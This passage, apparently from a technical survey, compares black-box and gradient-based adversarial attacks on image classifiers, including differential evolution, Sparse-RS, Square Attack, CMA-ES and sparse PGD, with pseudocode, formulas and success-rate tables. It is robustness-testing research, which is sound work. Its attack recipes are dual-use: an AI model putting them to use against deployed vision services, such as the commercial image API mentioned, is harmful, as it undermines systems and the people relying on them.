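change k random pixels to random extreme colours
query the model
until the label changes or the budget runs out:
    restore a share a of the changed pixels
    give the same number of other pixels random extreme colours
    query the model
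    if the score has not improved, undo this step
    reduce a according to a fixed schedule
```

With $k$ = 50 and $a$ = 0.2, for example, each step would exchange ten of the 50 pixels. The steps shrink over time, as in DE, but their size follows a preset schedule rather than the spread of a population. For untargeted attacks, the score is the margin between the true class and the highest-ranked wrong class.

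On 500 ImageNet images, with 50 pixels and at most 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS raised the error of a VGG-16 to 98.2% and that of a ResNet-50 to 95.8%, including images they misclassified before the attack. CornerSearch reached only 82% and 72% on a sample of 100 images, although it had 600,000 queries. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled the VGG-16 on every image it had classified correctly. This took 171 queries on average, but the median was 25, so for half of the images the search ended before the scores could guide it much.

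Why does such a simple method work with so many variables? Croce and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with $d$ features that are either on or off, and a search that exchanges one changed feature at a time. The expected number of queries until all $k$ changed features are among the $m$ most damaging is less than

$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}.$$

An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values. Finding 50 changes among the 5,050 most damaging would take fewer than 8,900 queries on average, while measuring every value separately would take about 150,000. If all 50 had to be among the top 550, the bound would rise to about 89,000. The search takes few queries because an attack needs enough damaging changes, but they don't have to be the best ones. The result holds only approximately for neural networks, and only close to the original image.

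DE probably suits this task less well. The ImageNet comparison did not include DE, so there is no direct measurement, but the usual encoding has an obvious weakness. It represents a candidate with 50 pixels as an ordered list of 250 numbers, although the order of the pixels does not affect the image. DE subtracts the third pixel in one list from the third pixel in another, and the two may be unrelated. Two candidates that describe the same altered image can produce a large difference vector if they list the pixels in different orders. Sparse-RS avoids this problem by treating the pixels as a set.

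A stronger search can show that a model is less robust than it seemed. Schott and colleagues designed two classifiers of handwritten digits, ABS and Binary ABS, that seemed unusually robust. When an attack could change 12 pixels, Pointwise with ten restarts produced errors on 31% of 100 test images for ABS and 23% for Binary ABS. Sparse-RS, with five restarts of 10,000 queries each, raised these rates to 55% and 51%, so much of the classifiers' apparent robustness was due to the weaker search.

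### Square Attack and the shape of the change

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published in 2020, uses the same accept-if-better rule under an L∞ limit. It first covers the image with random vertical stripes, which raise or lower the colour values by the full amount allowed. Each step then picks a square at a random position, shifts its red, green and blue values up or down by the full amount, and keeps the change if the score improves. The squares start large and shrink as the search proceeds. The attack uses squares because convolutional networks have been found to be particularly sensitive to square changes.

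Roith and colleagues quote Square Attack's results on ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The attack failed on 0.3% of images for InceptionV3 and 0.0% for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. It averaged 197, 73 and 31 queries on the three networks, respectively. The median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the stripes the attack starts with were enough to fool the network about half the time.

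The kind of change an attack proposes seems to matter more than whether it keeps one candidate or several. Roith and colleagues provide some evidence with consensus-based optimisation (CBO), a population method whose candidates drift towards a weighted average of the population while moving randomly. They first used CBO to adjust the sizes and positions of 50 squares, and the attack failed on 20.9% of images for InceptionV3. The failure rate fell to 1.2% when they let each candidate change by adding random squares, as in Square Attack. They also reduced the population from 50 to 10 and adjusted another setting, so the random squares may not explain the entire improvement.

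CBO did benefit from its population in a smaller test on 50 images, where it needed fewer queries when its candidates were drawn towards their average than when each searched alone. But averaging blurs the squares, and Square Attack still needed fewer queries with one candidate.

### Direct comparisons at one pixel

Roith and colleagues ran DE, CBO and a single-candidate search on 1,000 ImageNet images under the same one-pixel limit. The single-candidate search drew its random steps from a Cauchy distribution, which produces mostly short steps and an occasional very long one. The budget was again 10,000 queries, or 40,000 for AlexNet.

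| Untargeted success | InceptionV3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| CBO | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Single candidate | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Using a population clearly helped here. DE found about 1.7 times as many adversarial examples as the single-candidate search on InceptionV3, and more than twice as many on the other two networks. DE's difference vectors seem to offer no special advantage, since CBO did equally well without them. Two methods that estimate a gradient from random samples did worst, with success rates between 1.7% and 3.8%, probably because the score hardly changes in most directions around a randomly chosen pixel.

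However, the single-candidate search was a weak baseline. On InceptionV3 and VGG-16, its successes took only about 30 queries on average, so it usually either succeeded almost at once or got stuck for the rest of the budget. Restarting it from a new random pixel every few hundred queries would be an easy improvement and give it some of the variety that a population has from the start.

The comparison omits blind sampling, which would be a more informative baseline for one-pixel attacks. Sparse-RS becomes blind sampling when $k$ = 1, because restoring the only changed pixel and altering another leaves nothing of the old candidate. On AlexNet, half of DE's successes took no more than 785 queries. With the full budget of 40,000 queries, blind sampling would have a 95% chance of finding a region of successful attacks that covers 0.0075% of the search space. It might therefore match many of DE's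 successes, but only running it would show how many.

Image size also affects the choice. Roith and colleagues point out that searching over extreme colours makes sense only if the budget is smaller than the number of queries needed to try every such colour at every pixel. On CIFAR-10, an exhaustive search takes 8,192 queries, fewer than the usual budget of 10,000, so a tester should run it first and then use DE to look for intermediate colours. On ImageNet, 10,000 queries cover only 2.5% of the combinations of pixel and extreme colour. Random sampling would then succeed half the time if about 28 of those combinations worked, and DE has more room to improve on it.

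*One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) presents a more recent alternative, OPPSLA, which automatically generates a program to guide the search for a given classifier before the attack begins. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, it succeeded at least as often as existing one-pixel attacks, often with a tenth of the queries. The programs also work on other classifiers, whereas DE starts from scratch with every image. That makes OPPSLA attractive for testing thousands of images, but for a handful, generating the program could take more work than it saves.

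## Changing every pixel: differential evolution against other evolutionary methods

Under an L∞ limit, a candidate has thousands of numbers instead of five, but comparing a trial with its parent still shows only which is better. A run of 10,000 queries gives about three comparisons per variable on CIFAR-10, and one for every 15 variables on a typical ImageNet photograph.

The results are also harder to interpret. At a high crossover rate, a CIFAR-10 trial vector takes thousands of values from the mutant. Some help the attack and others hurt it, but DE has to accept or reject them together. Other evolutionary methods have the same problem but get different information from their samples.

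### What other methods learn from their samples

The (1+1) evolution strategy, the accept-if-better search with a single candidate, can adjust its step size $\sigma$ during the search. In a common version, $\sigma$ doubles after every success and is divided by $2^{1/4}$, about 1.19, after every failure. One success cancels four failures, so the steps grow when more than one proposal in five succeeds. This rule adapts the length of the steps but not their direction. DE has no such rule for its step length.

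CMA-ES also learns about directions. It draws its candidates from a normal distribution with mean $m$, step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$:

$$x_i = m + \sigma y_i, \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C).$$

It ranks the candidates, moves the mean to a weighted average of the best ones, and updates the covariance matrix with the steps that led to them:

$$C \leftarrow (1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C + c_1\,p\,p^{T} + c_\mu \sum_i w_i\, y_i\, y_i^{T}$$

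Here $p$ is a running average of the mean's recent moves, $w_i$ are weights that favour better candidates, and $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ are learning rates. If the best candidates tend to brighten one pixel and darken another, the entry of $C$ for that pair becomes negative, and more candidates in the next generation do both. DE's difference vectors can also capture this correlation, but only while the population contains candidates that show it. CMA-ES averages over many candidates and generations, so a single lucky sample has less effect.

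The full covariance matrix has about 4.7 million separate entries for a CIFAR-10 image, far more than can be estimated from 10,000 queries. Diagonal CMA-ES reduces the number of estimates by learning only one variance per variable and ignoring the relations between variables.

A genetic algorithm selects its better candidates as parents, combines values from two parents to make each child, and then changes a few values at random. Better candidates have more children, whereas DE compares every candidate, however poor, with exactly one trial candidate per generation. A genetic algorithm finds which values work well, but not how far or in which direction to move. GenAttack (Alzantot and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attack that uses a genetic algorithm. *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports that GenAttack also reduces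 the number of variables and adjusts its own settings during the search.

The ranking of these methods can depend on their settings. *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared several of them on 784-pixel handwritten digits. Every search ran until the network predicted a chosen wrong digit, so a smaller change meant a better search. With 25 candidates, CMA-ES needed an average L2 change of 1.46 and a simple genetic algorithm needed 1.95. With 100 candidates, the genetic algorithm improved to 1.79 and CMA-ES worsened to 1.83.

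### DE and CMA-ES on the same task

Kotyan and Vargas compared DE with CMA-ES by attacking a ResNet and a CapsNet on 100 CIFAR-10 images. A CapsNet groups its units into "capsules" and passes signals between layers differently from an ordinary convolutional network. The table gives the success rates for limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10, counted in pixels for the L0 attack and in colour levels for the L∞ attack.

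| | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, L0: DE | 24% | 70% | 75% | 79% |
| ResNet, L0: CMA-ES | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| CapsNet, L0: DE | 21% | 37% | 49% | 57% |
| CapsNet, L0: CMA-ES | 20% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| ResNet, L∞: DE | 5% | 23% | 53% | 82% |
| ResNet, L∞: CMA-ES | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| CapsNet, L∞: DE | 11% | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| CapsNet, L∞: CMA-ES | 13% | 34% | 72% | 97% |

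With few pixels, where each candidate has between 5 and 50 numbers, DE did better in six of the eight settings, although Kotyan and Vargas write that the two methods won equally often. Three of the eight gaps are only one or two percentage points, too small to be meaningful on 100 images. DE's clearest leads were on the ResNet with one or three pixels and on the CapsNet with ten.

Under the L∞ limit, CMA-ES beat DE in all eight settings, six of them by wide margins. The choice of optimiser changed which network looked more robust. At a limit of 10, DE succeeded on 82% of images for the ResNet and 23% for the CapsNet, so a tester who ran only DE would have considered the CapsNet much safer. CMA-ES succeeded on 83% for the ResNet and 97% for the CapsNet.

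Kotyan and Vargas suggest that some of DE's variables converge too early, while CMA-ES keeps producing slightly different candidates. DE also replaced out-of-range values with random permitted ones, whereas CMA-ES moved them to the nearest limit. Under an L∞ limit, the strongest changes tend to use the full amount allowed, so moving a value to the limit helps, while replacing it at random loses the progress made because the new value uses only half of the limit on average.

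However, the repair rule can't explain the whole gap. On the ResNet, CMA-ES succeeded more often with a limit of 1 than DE did with a limit of 3, and on the CapsNet, CMA-ES succeeded more often with a limit of 3 than DE did with a limit of 10. Even if DE's changes had only half the permitted strength, DE should have succeeded more often in both comparisons.

### Defended networks

Kotyan and Vargas then used CMA-ES to attack three defended versions of the ResNet. The first was trained on L∞ adversarial examples. The second used feature squeezing, which simplifies the image, for instance by reducing its colour depth. The third used total variance minimisation, which smooths the image before the network classifies it.

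| | Accuracy without attack | 1 pixel | 10 pixels | L∞ limit 1 | L∞ limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.7% | 12% | 85% | 33% | 83% |
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 22% | 86% | 3% | 57% |
| Feature squeezing | 92.4% | 17% | 78% | 26% | 74% |
| Total variance minimisation | 47.6% | 16% | 24% | 4% | 14% |

Adversarial training protected much better against the kind of change used in training. At an L∞ limit of 3, the success rate fell from 71% to 12%, but with three pixels it stayed at 52%. The apparent rise at one pixel, from 12% to 22%, is probably an artefact of the optimiser. DE had reached 24% on the undefended ResNet, so CMA-ES was missing about half of the ResNet's one-pixel weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues' finding that L∞ adversarial training halves one-pixel success is more reliable because it is based on 1,000 images and a stronger one-pixel search.

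Feature squeezing hardly helped, probably because the search adapted to it. Attacks succeeded least often against total variance minimisation, but with that defence the classifier got more than half of the unaltered images wrong. Kotyan and Vargas point out that the defence was designed for ImageNet and transferred badly to small images.

Attacks with similar success rates can also expose different weaknesses. On the undefended ResNet, the two attacks with a limit of 10 succeeded almost equally often, yet about 17% of the images were vulnerable to only one of them. So a few-pixel test, where DE is strong, can't replace an L∞ test.

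### Tiling an ImageNet photograph

In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) tested a wider range of methods on ImageNet. Their main target, InceptionV3, takes images of 299×299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. To search over fewer values, they divided the image into a grid of square tiles and applied the same change to every pixel in a tile. With 50 tiles along each side and a separate value for each colour, a candidate has 7,500 numbers. With 30 tiles along each side it has 2,700, fewer than for an untiled CIFAR-10 image.

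Tiling rules out most possible changes but keeps many of the useful ones, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, as Ilyas and colleagues had found earlier. Tiles also affect a convolutional network more than independent noise does. With 50 tiles per side, each tile covers about 36 pixels. If each pixel's value goes up or down at random by 0.05, the tile's average typically changes by less than 0.01, whereas shifting all the pixels together changes it by the full 0.05.

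Meunier and colleagues found that a single random tiled change often fooled the network, so any search that begins with tiled noise gets many successes in its first few queries. The most effective number of tiles was the same for all three networks they tested and did not depend on the size of the change.

They attacked 10,000 correctly classified images with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. They used the default settings for each optimiser in Nevergrad, Facebook's library of derivative-free methods. They tested two versions of the (1+1) strategy, one with normally distributed steps and one with Cauchy steps, which are occasionally very long.

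| | Success, 30 tiles | Success, 50 tiles | Median queries, 50 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 98.9% | 99.2% | 259 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 97.2% | 98.7% | 191 |
| (1+1), Cauchy steps | 95.2% | 97.3% | 63 |
| (1+1), normal steps | 87.6% | 92.8% | 66 |
| DE | 78.8% | 76.0% | 149 |
| Random search | 37.9% | 38.2% | 5 |

DE found twice as many adversarial examples as random search but failed on about a quarter of the images, while CMA-ES failed on fewer than 1%. DE's lower median query count is misleading because it leaves out the failed searches. If each failed search counts as 10,000 queries, DE averaged about 2,900 queries per image and CMA-ES about 700.

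The ranking was reversed at one pixel, where DE beat the single-candidate search with Cauchy steps in Roith and colleagues' test on the same network. A population helps the search avoid getting stuck when there are only five numbers to optimise, but with thousands it spreads the queries over many candidates that each improve slowly.

For untargeted attacks, learning the relations between variables helped little, with full CMA-ES only half a percentage point ahead of the diagonal version at 50 tiles. Targeted attacks need more precision. With up to 100,000 queries, full CMA-ES succeeded on all 1,000 images tested, diagonal CMA-ES on 94.0% and the Cauchy strategy on 83.2%.

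### Is the edge of the range to blame?

Meunier and colleagues suggest that DE performed poorly because the best changes lie at the edge of the permitted range. To respect the limit without repairs, they let each variable $w$ take any value and computed the change to the image as

$$\delta = 0.05\,\tanh(w).$$

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so $\delta$ never exceeds the limit and reaches it only as $w$ goes to infinity. A method that increases its step size quickly should have an advantage, because long steps reach large values of $w$ sooner. Cauchy steps are long more often than normal ones, so their better results fit this explanation.

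The change reaches its limit only as $w$ goes to infinity, but it already uses 96% of the limit at $w$ = 2 and 99.5% at $w$ = 3. If the starting values come from a standard normal distribution, the average change starts at about 56% of the limit. DE would have to move each variable by only two or three units, which its difference vectors can easily do if differences in fitness favour moves in the right direction.

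The number of variables seems at least as important. When the grid grew from 30 to 50 tiles per side, the optimum stayed at infinity, but each candidate had almost three times as many variables. All four evolution strategies improved, because the finer grid permits better changes, but DE fell from 78.8% to 76.0%, a drop too large to be chance on 10,000 images. DE also lost to CMA-ES in Kotyan and Vargas's L∞ tests, which had finite limits and no tanh.

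DE's default settings may also be part of the reason, and nobody seems to have tested how much tuning would help it here. The edge better explains why random search failed. If its samples also used only about half of the limit, most were weaker than the full-strength tiled noise that often fools these networks in one query.

### Comparisons of other evolution strategies

Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, compared CMA-ES with the (1+1) strategy and NES, which estimates a gradient from random samples. They also found CMA-ES the strongest. They searched for a 32×32-pixel change (3,072 numbers) and enlarged it to 224×224. The limit was again 0.05, with at most 10,000 queries.

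| | VGG-16 | InceptionV3 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 100% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| NES | 94.9% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 4.2% |
| (1+1) strategy | 80.2% | 69.5% | 70.7% | 6.2% |

The untargeted task is too easy to separate the methods well. On VGG-16, all three needed a median of three queries, so for half of the images the random start was almost enough. The starting values came from a standard normal distribution, and clipping them to ±0.05 puts about 96% of them exactly at the limit. The methods differ more on harder tasks. With a limit of 0.01 on ResNet-50, CMA-ES succeeded on 83.5% of images, NES on 35.7% and the (1+1) strategy on 22.1%.

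Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES benefits from having a population, but their experiment can't show this because CMA-ES used 25 candidates and NES only one. NES normally averages over many samples. Their (1+1) strategy also succeeded on only 69.5% of images for InceptionV3, while Meunier and colleagues reached 92.8% to 97.3% at 50 tiles. A likely reason is how Qiu and colleagues enforced the perturbation limit. If values of 0.8 and 0.7 are both clipped to 0.05, moving between them wastes a query because the image doesn't change.

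Roith and colleagues measured a similar effect in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Diagonal CMA-ES averaged 840 queries with the tanh formula, but 984 when they clipped only the image and let the candidates exceed the limit. They attribute the difference to flat regions, where different candidates produce the same image.

The same experiment included consensus-based optimisation (CBO), which updates each candidate $x_i$ by the rule

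$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - a\,(x_i-c) + b\,(x_i-c)\odot \xi_i$$

Here $c$ is the population's weighted average, in which better candidates count for more, and $\xi_i$ is random noise. The $\odot$ means that each coordinate has its own noise. The constant $a$ sets the strength of the pull towards $c$, and $b$ sets the strength of the noise. As in DE, the steps shrink when the population contracts. But the direction of every move depends on the scores of the whole population, whereas DE uses scores only to choose between a trial and its parent.

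On CIFAR-10, CBO averaged 494 queries and never failed. In untargeted attacks on InceptionV3 with 50 tiles per side, it failed on 1.5% of images and averaged 417 queries per success. Roith and colleagues compared this with Meunier and colleagues' published result for CMA-ES of 0.8% failures and 630 queries.

However, the two experiments used different fitness functions. CBO optimised the margin between the true class and the best wrong class, while the CMA-ES figure comes from searches that only lowered the true class's probability. When Meunier and colleagues used a margin, CMA-ES failed on 0.6% of images with an average of 491 queries, and the Cauchy strategy failed on 1.2% with an average of 347. CBO therefore has no clear advantage over a search with one candidate. On targeted ImageNet attacks, CBO did worst of the methods Roith and colleagues tried.

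### Adapting DE to more variables

An early attempt to extend DE raised the number of pixels only to five. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) used candidates with 25 numbers and added a penalty for large colour changes:

$$\text{fitness} = 0.25\,P + 0.75\,C$$

The search minimises this sum, where $P$ is the probability of the true class and $C$ measures the average change to the altered pixels. On the AllConv network, the attack had a success rate of 72.3% and an average change of about 25 per colour value, compared with 123 in the original one-pixel attack. Su and colleagues reported 87.3% for five pixels without a penalty, so the extra pixels seem to have mainly made each change smaller.

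The study also varied F and gave positions and colours separate crossover rates. With 25 variables, DE's settings hardly affected the success rate on AllConv, which stayed between 70.6% and 72.3%, a range well within the margin of error for 500 images.

On AlexNet, the attack changed 31.9% of labels with an average colour change of 2.4 on the 0–255 scale. Such a small change to five pixels can alter the label only if the image was almost tied between two classes. Every variant used its full budget of 40,000 evaluations on average, even though it was optimising only 25 numbers. The experiment shows that DE can handle a few pixels, but not whether it can handle thousands of variables.

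Lin and colleagues kept all the variables but simplified what DE had to find. Many gradient-based attacks use only the sign of the gradient, which indicates whether to raise or lower each pixel value. In their method, BMI-FGSM, a candidate is a list of +1s and −1s, one per value, and the mutation becomes

$$v = \operatorname{sign}\big(x_{r_1} + F\,(x_{r_2}-x_{r_3})\big).$$

They set F to 1, which effectively removes the scaled difference. Where $x_{r_2}$ and $x_{r_3}$ have the same sign, their difference is zero and the mutant copies $x_{r_1}$. Where their signs differ, the difference is +2 or −2, which outweighs $x_{r_1}$, so the mutant copies $x_{r_2}$. Mutation therefore only recombines existing signs, like a genetic algorithm, and cannot restore a sign that has disappeared from the population at a given coordinate.

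On CIFAR-10, the attack runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, DE searches for a good sign pattern for 100 generations with 100 candidates. It tests each pattern by applying it over the whole remaining distance, because a single short step may hardly change the score. The attack then moves the image a twentieth of the permitted distance along the chosen pattern. The next round keeps the best 20 candidates and replaces the others with random ones, which brings back signs that the population had lost.

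With settings adapted from these, BMI-FGSM succeeded on 98.6% of ImageNet images in untargeted attacks on VGG-16, where success meant pushing the true class out of the top five predictions. The rate fell to 63.5% when DE worked on the altered images instead of sign patterns, to 70.3% when patterns were judged over a short step, and to 0% when every round started with an entirely random population.

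Sign patterns place every change at the edge of the permitted range, which removes the difficulty that Meunier and colleagues blamed. But the number of variables stays the same, so the attack needs many queries. Its first success on ImageNet came after about 861 generations, or roughly 86,000 queries with 100 candidates per generation. Tiled CMA-ES needed only a few hundred queries, though for the easier task of changing the top label. In a separate test on Alibaba's Aliyun image service, BMI-FGSM changed the top label of 23 of 25 images with at most 5,000 queries each, at twice the usual L∞ limit.

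*A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* presents DEceit, which can change any number of pixels, from one to all. It stores five numbers per pixel, two for position and three for colour, so a candidate covering a whole ImageNet photograph has 250,880 numbers, two thirds more than the colour values alone. When every pixel may change, the positions are unnecessary, and storing them makes the dimension problem worse.

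DEceit searches this space with 50 candidates for 50 generations. It sets F to 0.5 or 2 at random and switches between rand/1 and best/1 whenever a trial fails. Each trial is the average of the parent and the mutant, so the search would stay within the 49 dimensions that 50 candidates can span if the repair rule didn't replace out-of-range values with random ones. If the starting colours are uniformly random, a rand/1 trial with F = 2 needs about 29% of its colours redrawn in the first generation, so a large part of the search is random sampling.

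DEceit's published results look much better than its design would suggest. On InceptionV3, with an L∞ limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 98.8% of images with an average of 620 queries. But its fitness function counts how many images change their label, so for a single image it can only be 0 or 1. All unsuccessful candidates would then be tied, and DE would have nothing to guide its search. Perhaps the program used class scores that the paper doesn't describe.

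The one-pixel result is also hard to believe. DEceit's 46.1% on InceptionV3 is more than six times the 7.1% that Roith and colleagues found with ordinary DE, even though DEceit had about a quarter as many queries and a limit on the colour change. The paper also reports 535 queries for DEceit against 11,081 for GenAttack, but the GenAttack figure probably comes from targeted attacks, which are much harder.

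The fitness function makes more sense for a universal attack, which seeks one change that fools the model on many images. DEceit scores each candidate on 20,000 images, so even small improvements change the count of fooled images. A full run takes about 51 million queries, which is feasible on one's own copy of a model but not on a paid service. In a ten-pixel universal attack, ordinary DE fooled the model more often than CMA-ES or a genetic algorithm did. Each candidate had 50 numbers, as in Kotyan and Vargas's ten-pixel tests, where DE beat CMA-ES on the CapsNet but did slightly worse on the ResNet.

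## Comparison with gradient-based attacks

With white-box access, an attacker can compute how every pixel value affects the model's output, so they don't need a population to find a good direction. Most attacks on vision models use this gradient information. DE's results are hard to judge without comparing them to those of gradient-based attacks, but a fair comparison must apply the same limit on the image change to both methods, and the best-known comparison does not.

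### Gradient sign and projected gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction increases the model's loss $L$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,c)\big)$$

The loss is the quantity that training minimises, usually the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. In a toy image, four grey pixels have values 100, 120, 130 and 200. If the gradient's signs are +, −, + and −, moving each pixel by the limit of 3 in the direction of its sign gives 103, 117, 133 and 197.

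The fast gradient sign method follows from the argument that networks behave almost linearly. It changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. In a linear model with $n$ weights of average size $m$, this moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even if $\varepsilon$ stays the same. If the signs are chosen at random, their effects mostly cancel out. When all the weights are equally large, a random pattern typically moves the output by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which is 55 times less on a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times less on a 224×224 photograph.

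A single step of the fast gradient sign method gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10. The attack changed each preprocessed pixel value by at most 0.1, and those values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. But networks aren't linear, so one long step can miss misclassified inputs closer to the original image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change.

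Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,c))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the limit back to the nearest allowed one. The search usually starts from a random change within the limit, and a tester can repeat it from several starting points.

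### Information per step

One backward pass computes all 3,072 partial derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image. It takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so a full gradient step, which also includes a forward pass, takes about as much as three. Estimating the same derivatives by one-sided finite differences takes 3,073 queries. A DE generation of 400 candidates takes 400 queries and returns 400 scores, which selection uses only to decide whether each candidate replaces its parent.

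A 40-step PGD run takes the equivalent of 120 forward passes, while a full run of the original one-pixel attack takes 40,400 queries, 337 times as many.

A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. That suits an L∞ limit of 8 levels out of 255, but successful one-pixel attacks moved each colour value by more than 120 levels on average, so the gradient at the original image may predict their effect poorly. DE avoids this problem because it scores the image with the full change applied.

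### One pixel against all pixels

Su and colleagues set their results on the original CIFAR-10 test images beside those of greedy local search and the fast gradient sign method.

| | Pixels changed | Success, NiN | Success, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE | 1 | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Greedy local search | 30–33 | 97.89% | 97.98% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1,024 | 93.67% | 90.93% |

The three attacks searched different sets of images, so their results don't show which optimiser is better. DE could change only one of the 1,024 pixels, but to any colour. The gradient sign method changed every pixel by a fixed amount, which the table doesn't include. Its images would break DE's one-pixel limit, and most of DE's images would break any small L∞ limit. Even a perfect optimiser restricted to one pixel might succeed on only about 35% of the images, since later, more thorough searches hardly raised that figure.

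Su and colleagues conclude from the table that one pixel is enough for most natural images, but their own rates of 31% to 35% contradict this. They also expected DE to get stuck in local optima less often than gradient descent. Testing that requires a gradient attack limited to the same number of pixels.

### White-box attacks on a few pixels

An L0 limit is awkward for gradient methods because it requires a yes-or-no choice about each pixel. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) avoids this by treating the decision boundary as flat near the image. The attack first uses another gradient method to find a nearby point on the boundary. It then changes the most influential value until the image reaches the flat approximation. If the value reaches the end of its range first, the attack moves on to the next most influential one. If the label still hasn't changed when the image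 reaches the approximation, the attack repeats these steps from there.

A simpler version of the attack, without the range check, fooled a VGG-16 on almost every ImageNet photograph by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new pixel values were outside the valid colour range. Clipping them to that range cut the success rate to 13%.

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with DE on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They ran DE with one pixel, then two, and so on until it succeeded. Both attacks eventually fooled the networks on nearly every image, so the useful measures are the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image.

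| | Pixels, SparseFool | Pixels, DE | Time, SparseFool | Time, DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.07% | 0.15% | 0.34 s | 102.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.27% | 0.20% | 0.69 s | 167.4 s |
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.66% | 9.43% | 0.14 s | 310.2 s |

On CIFAR-10, DE needed only one or two pixels where the white-box attack needed 11 to 13, but it took about 270 times as long. On MNIST, DE was slower and also needed more pixels than the white-box attack, about 74 of the 784. This is probably because DE struggles with long candidates, and a candidate for 74 grey pixels has 222 numbers. Modas and colleagues tested DE on only 100 images because it was so slow.

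Random search outperformed the white-box attacks of the time even more clearly. Croce and colleagues compared their random-search attack, Sparse-RS, with PGD₀, a version of PGD that takes a gradient step on the whole image and then restores all but the permitted number of pixels. With 50 pixels allowed on ImageNet, PGD₀ raised the error of a VGG-16 to 87.0% and that of a ResNet-50 to 81.2%, while Sparse-RS exceeded 95% on both. With 24 pixels allowed on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, PGD₀ reached 68.7% and 72.7%, and Sparse-RS reached 85.7% and 81.0%.

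Better gradient attacks have since narrowed the gap. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, split the change into two parts,

$$\delta = p \odot m ,$$

where $p$ holds a colour change for every pixel and the mask $m$ is 1 for the pixels that the attack alters and 0 for the rest. Ordinary PGD steps update the colours. For the mask, the attack, called sPGD, gives every pixel a continuous score, improves the scores with the gradient, and selects the pixels with the highest ones. Small changes in the scores often leave the selection as it was, so sPGD draws new random scores when the mask has stayed the same for three steps. One version of the attack updates only the colours of selected pixels, and another updates all of them.

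The most thorough comparison so far is *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which also introduces a hybrid attack, GRS. The table shows the share of images that each network still classified correctly after 10,000 steps, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For sPGD, it shows the better of the two versions.

| | Pixels | sPGD | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
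| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 20 | 8.5% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against L∞ attacks | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 26.4% |

Sparse-RS was stronger than sPGD on seven of the 12 CIFAR-10 networks, but sPGD was stronger on three of the five ImageNet networks with a 50-pixel budget. Sparse-RS also used less computation, since a gradient step takes three times as much as a query.

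To find out why gradients help so unevenly, the study compared the effect that the gradient predicted for changing one more pixel with the actual effect. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet. It is weak because the prediction for a colour pixel can be wrong by up to $3\lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. On some networks this error is larger than the predicted effect.

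The gradient was more useful for choosing colours. The colour indicated by the gradient's signs was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the same nine networks, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

GRS uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels and colours, but keeps a change only if the true score improves. DE uses the same kind of selection, which mattered more than the gradient. On five CIFAR-10 networks, accepting every candidate left 11 to 29 percentage points more images correctly classified. Removing the gradient from an equally strong earlier version of GRS weakened the attack by only 1 to 6 points and cut the computation per step to a third.

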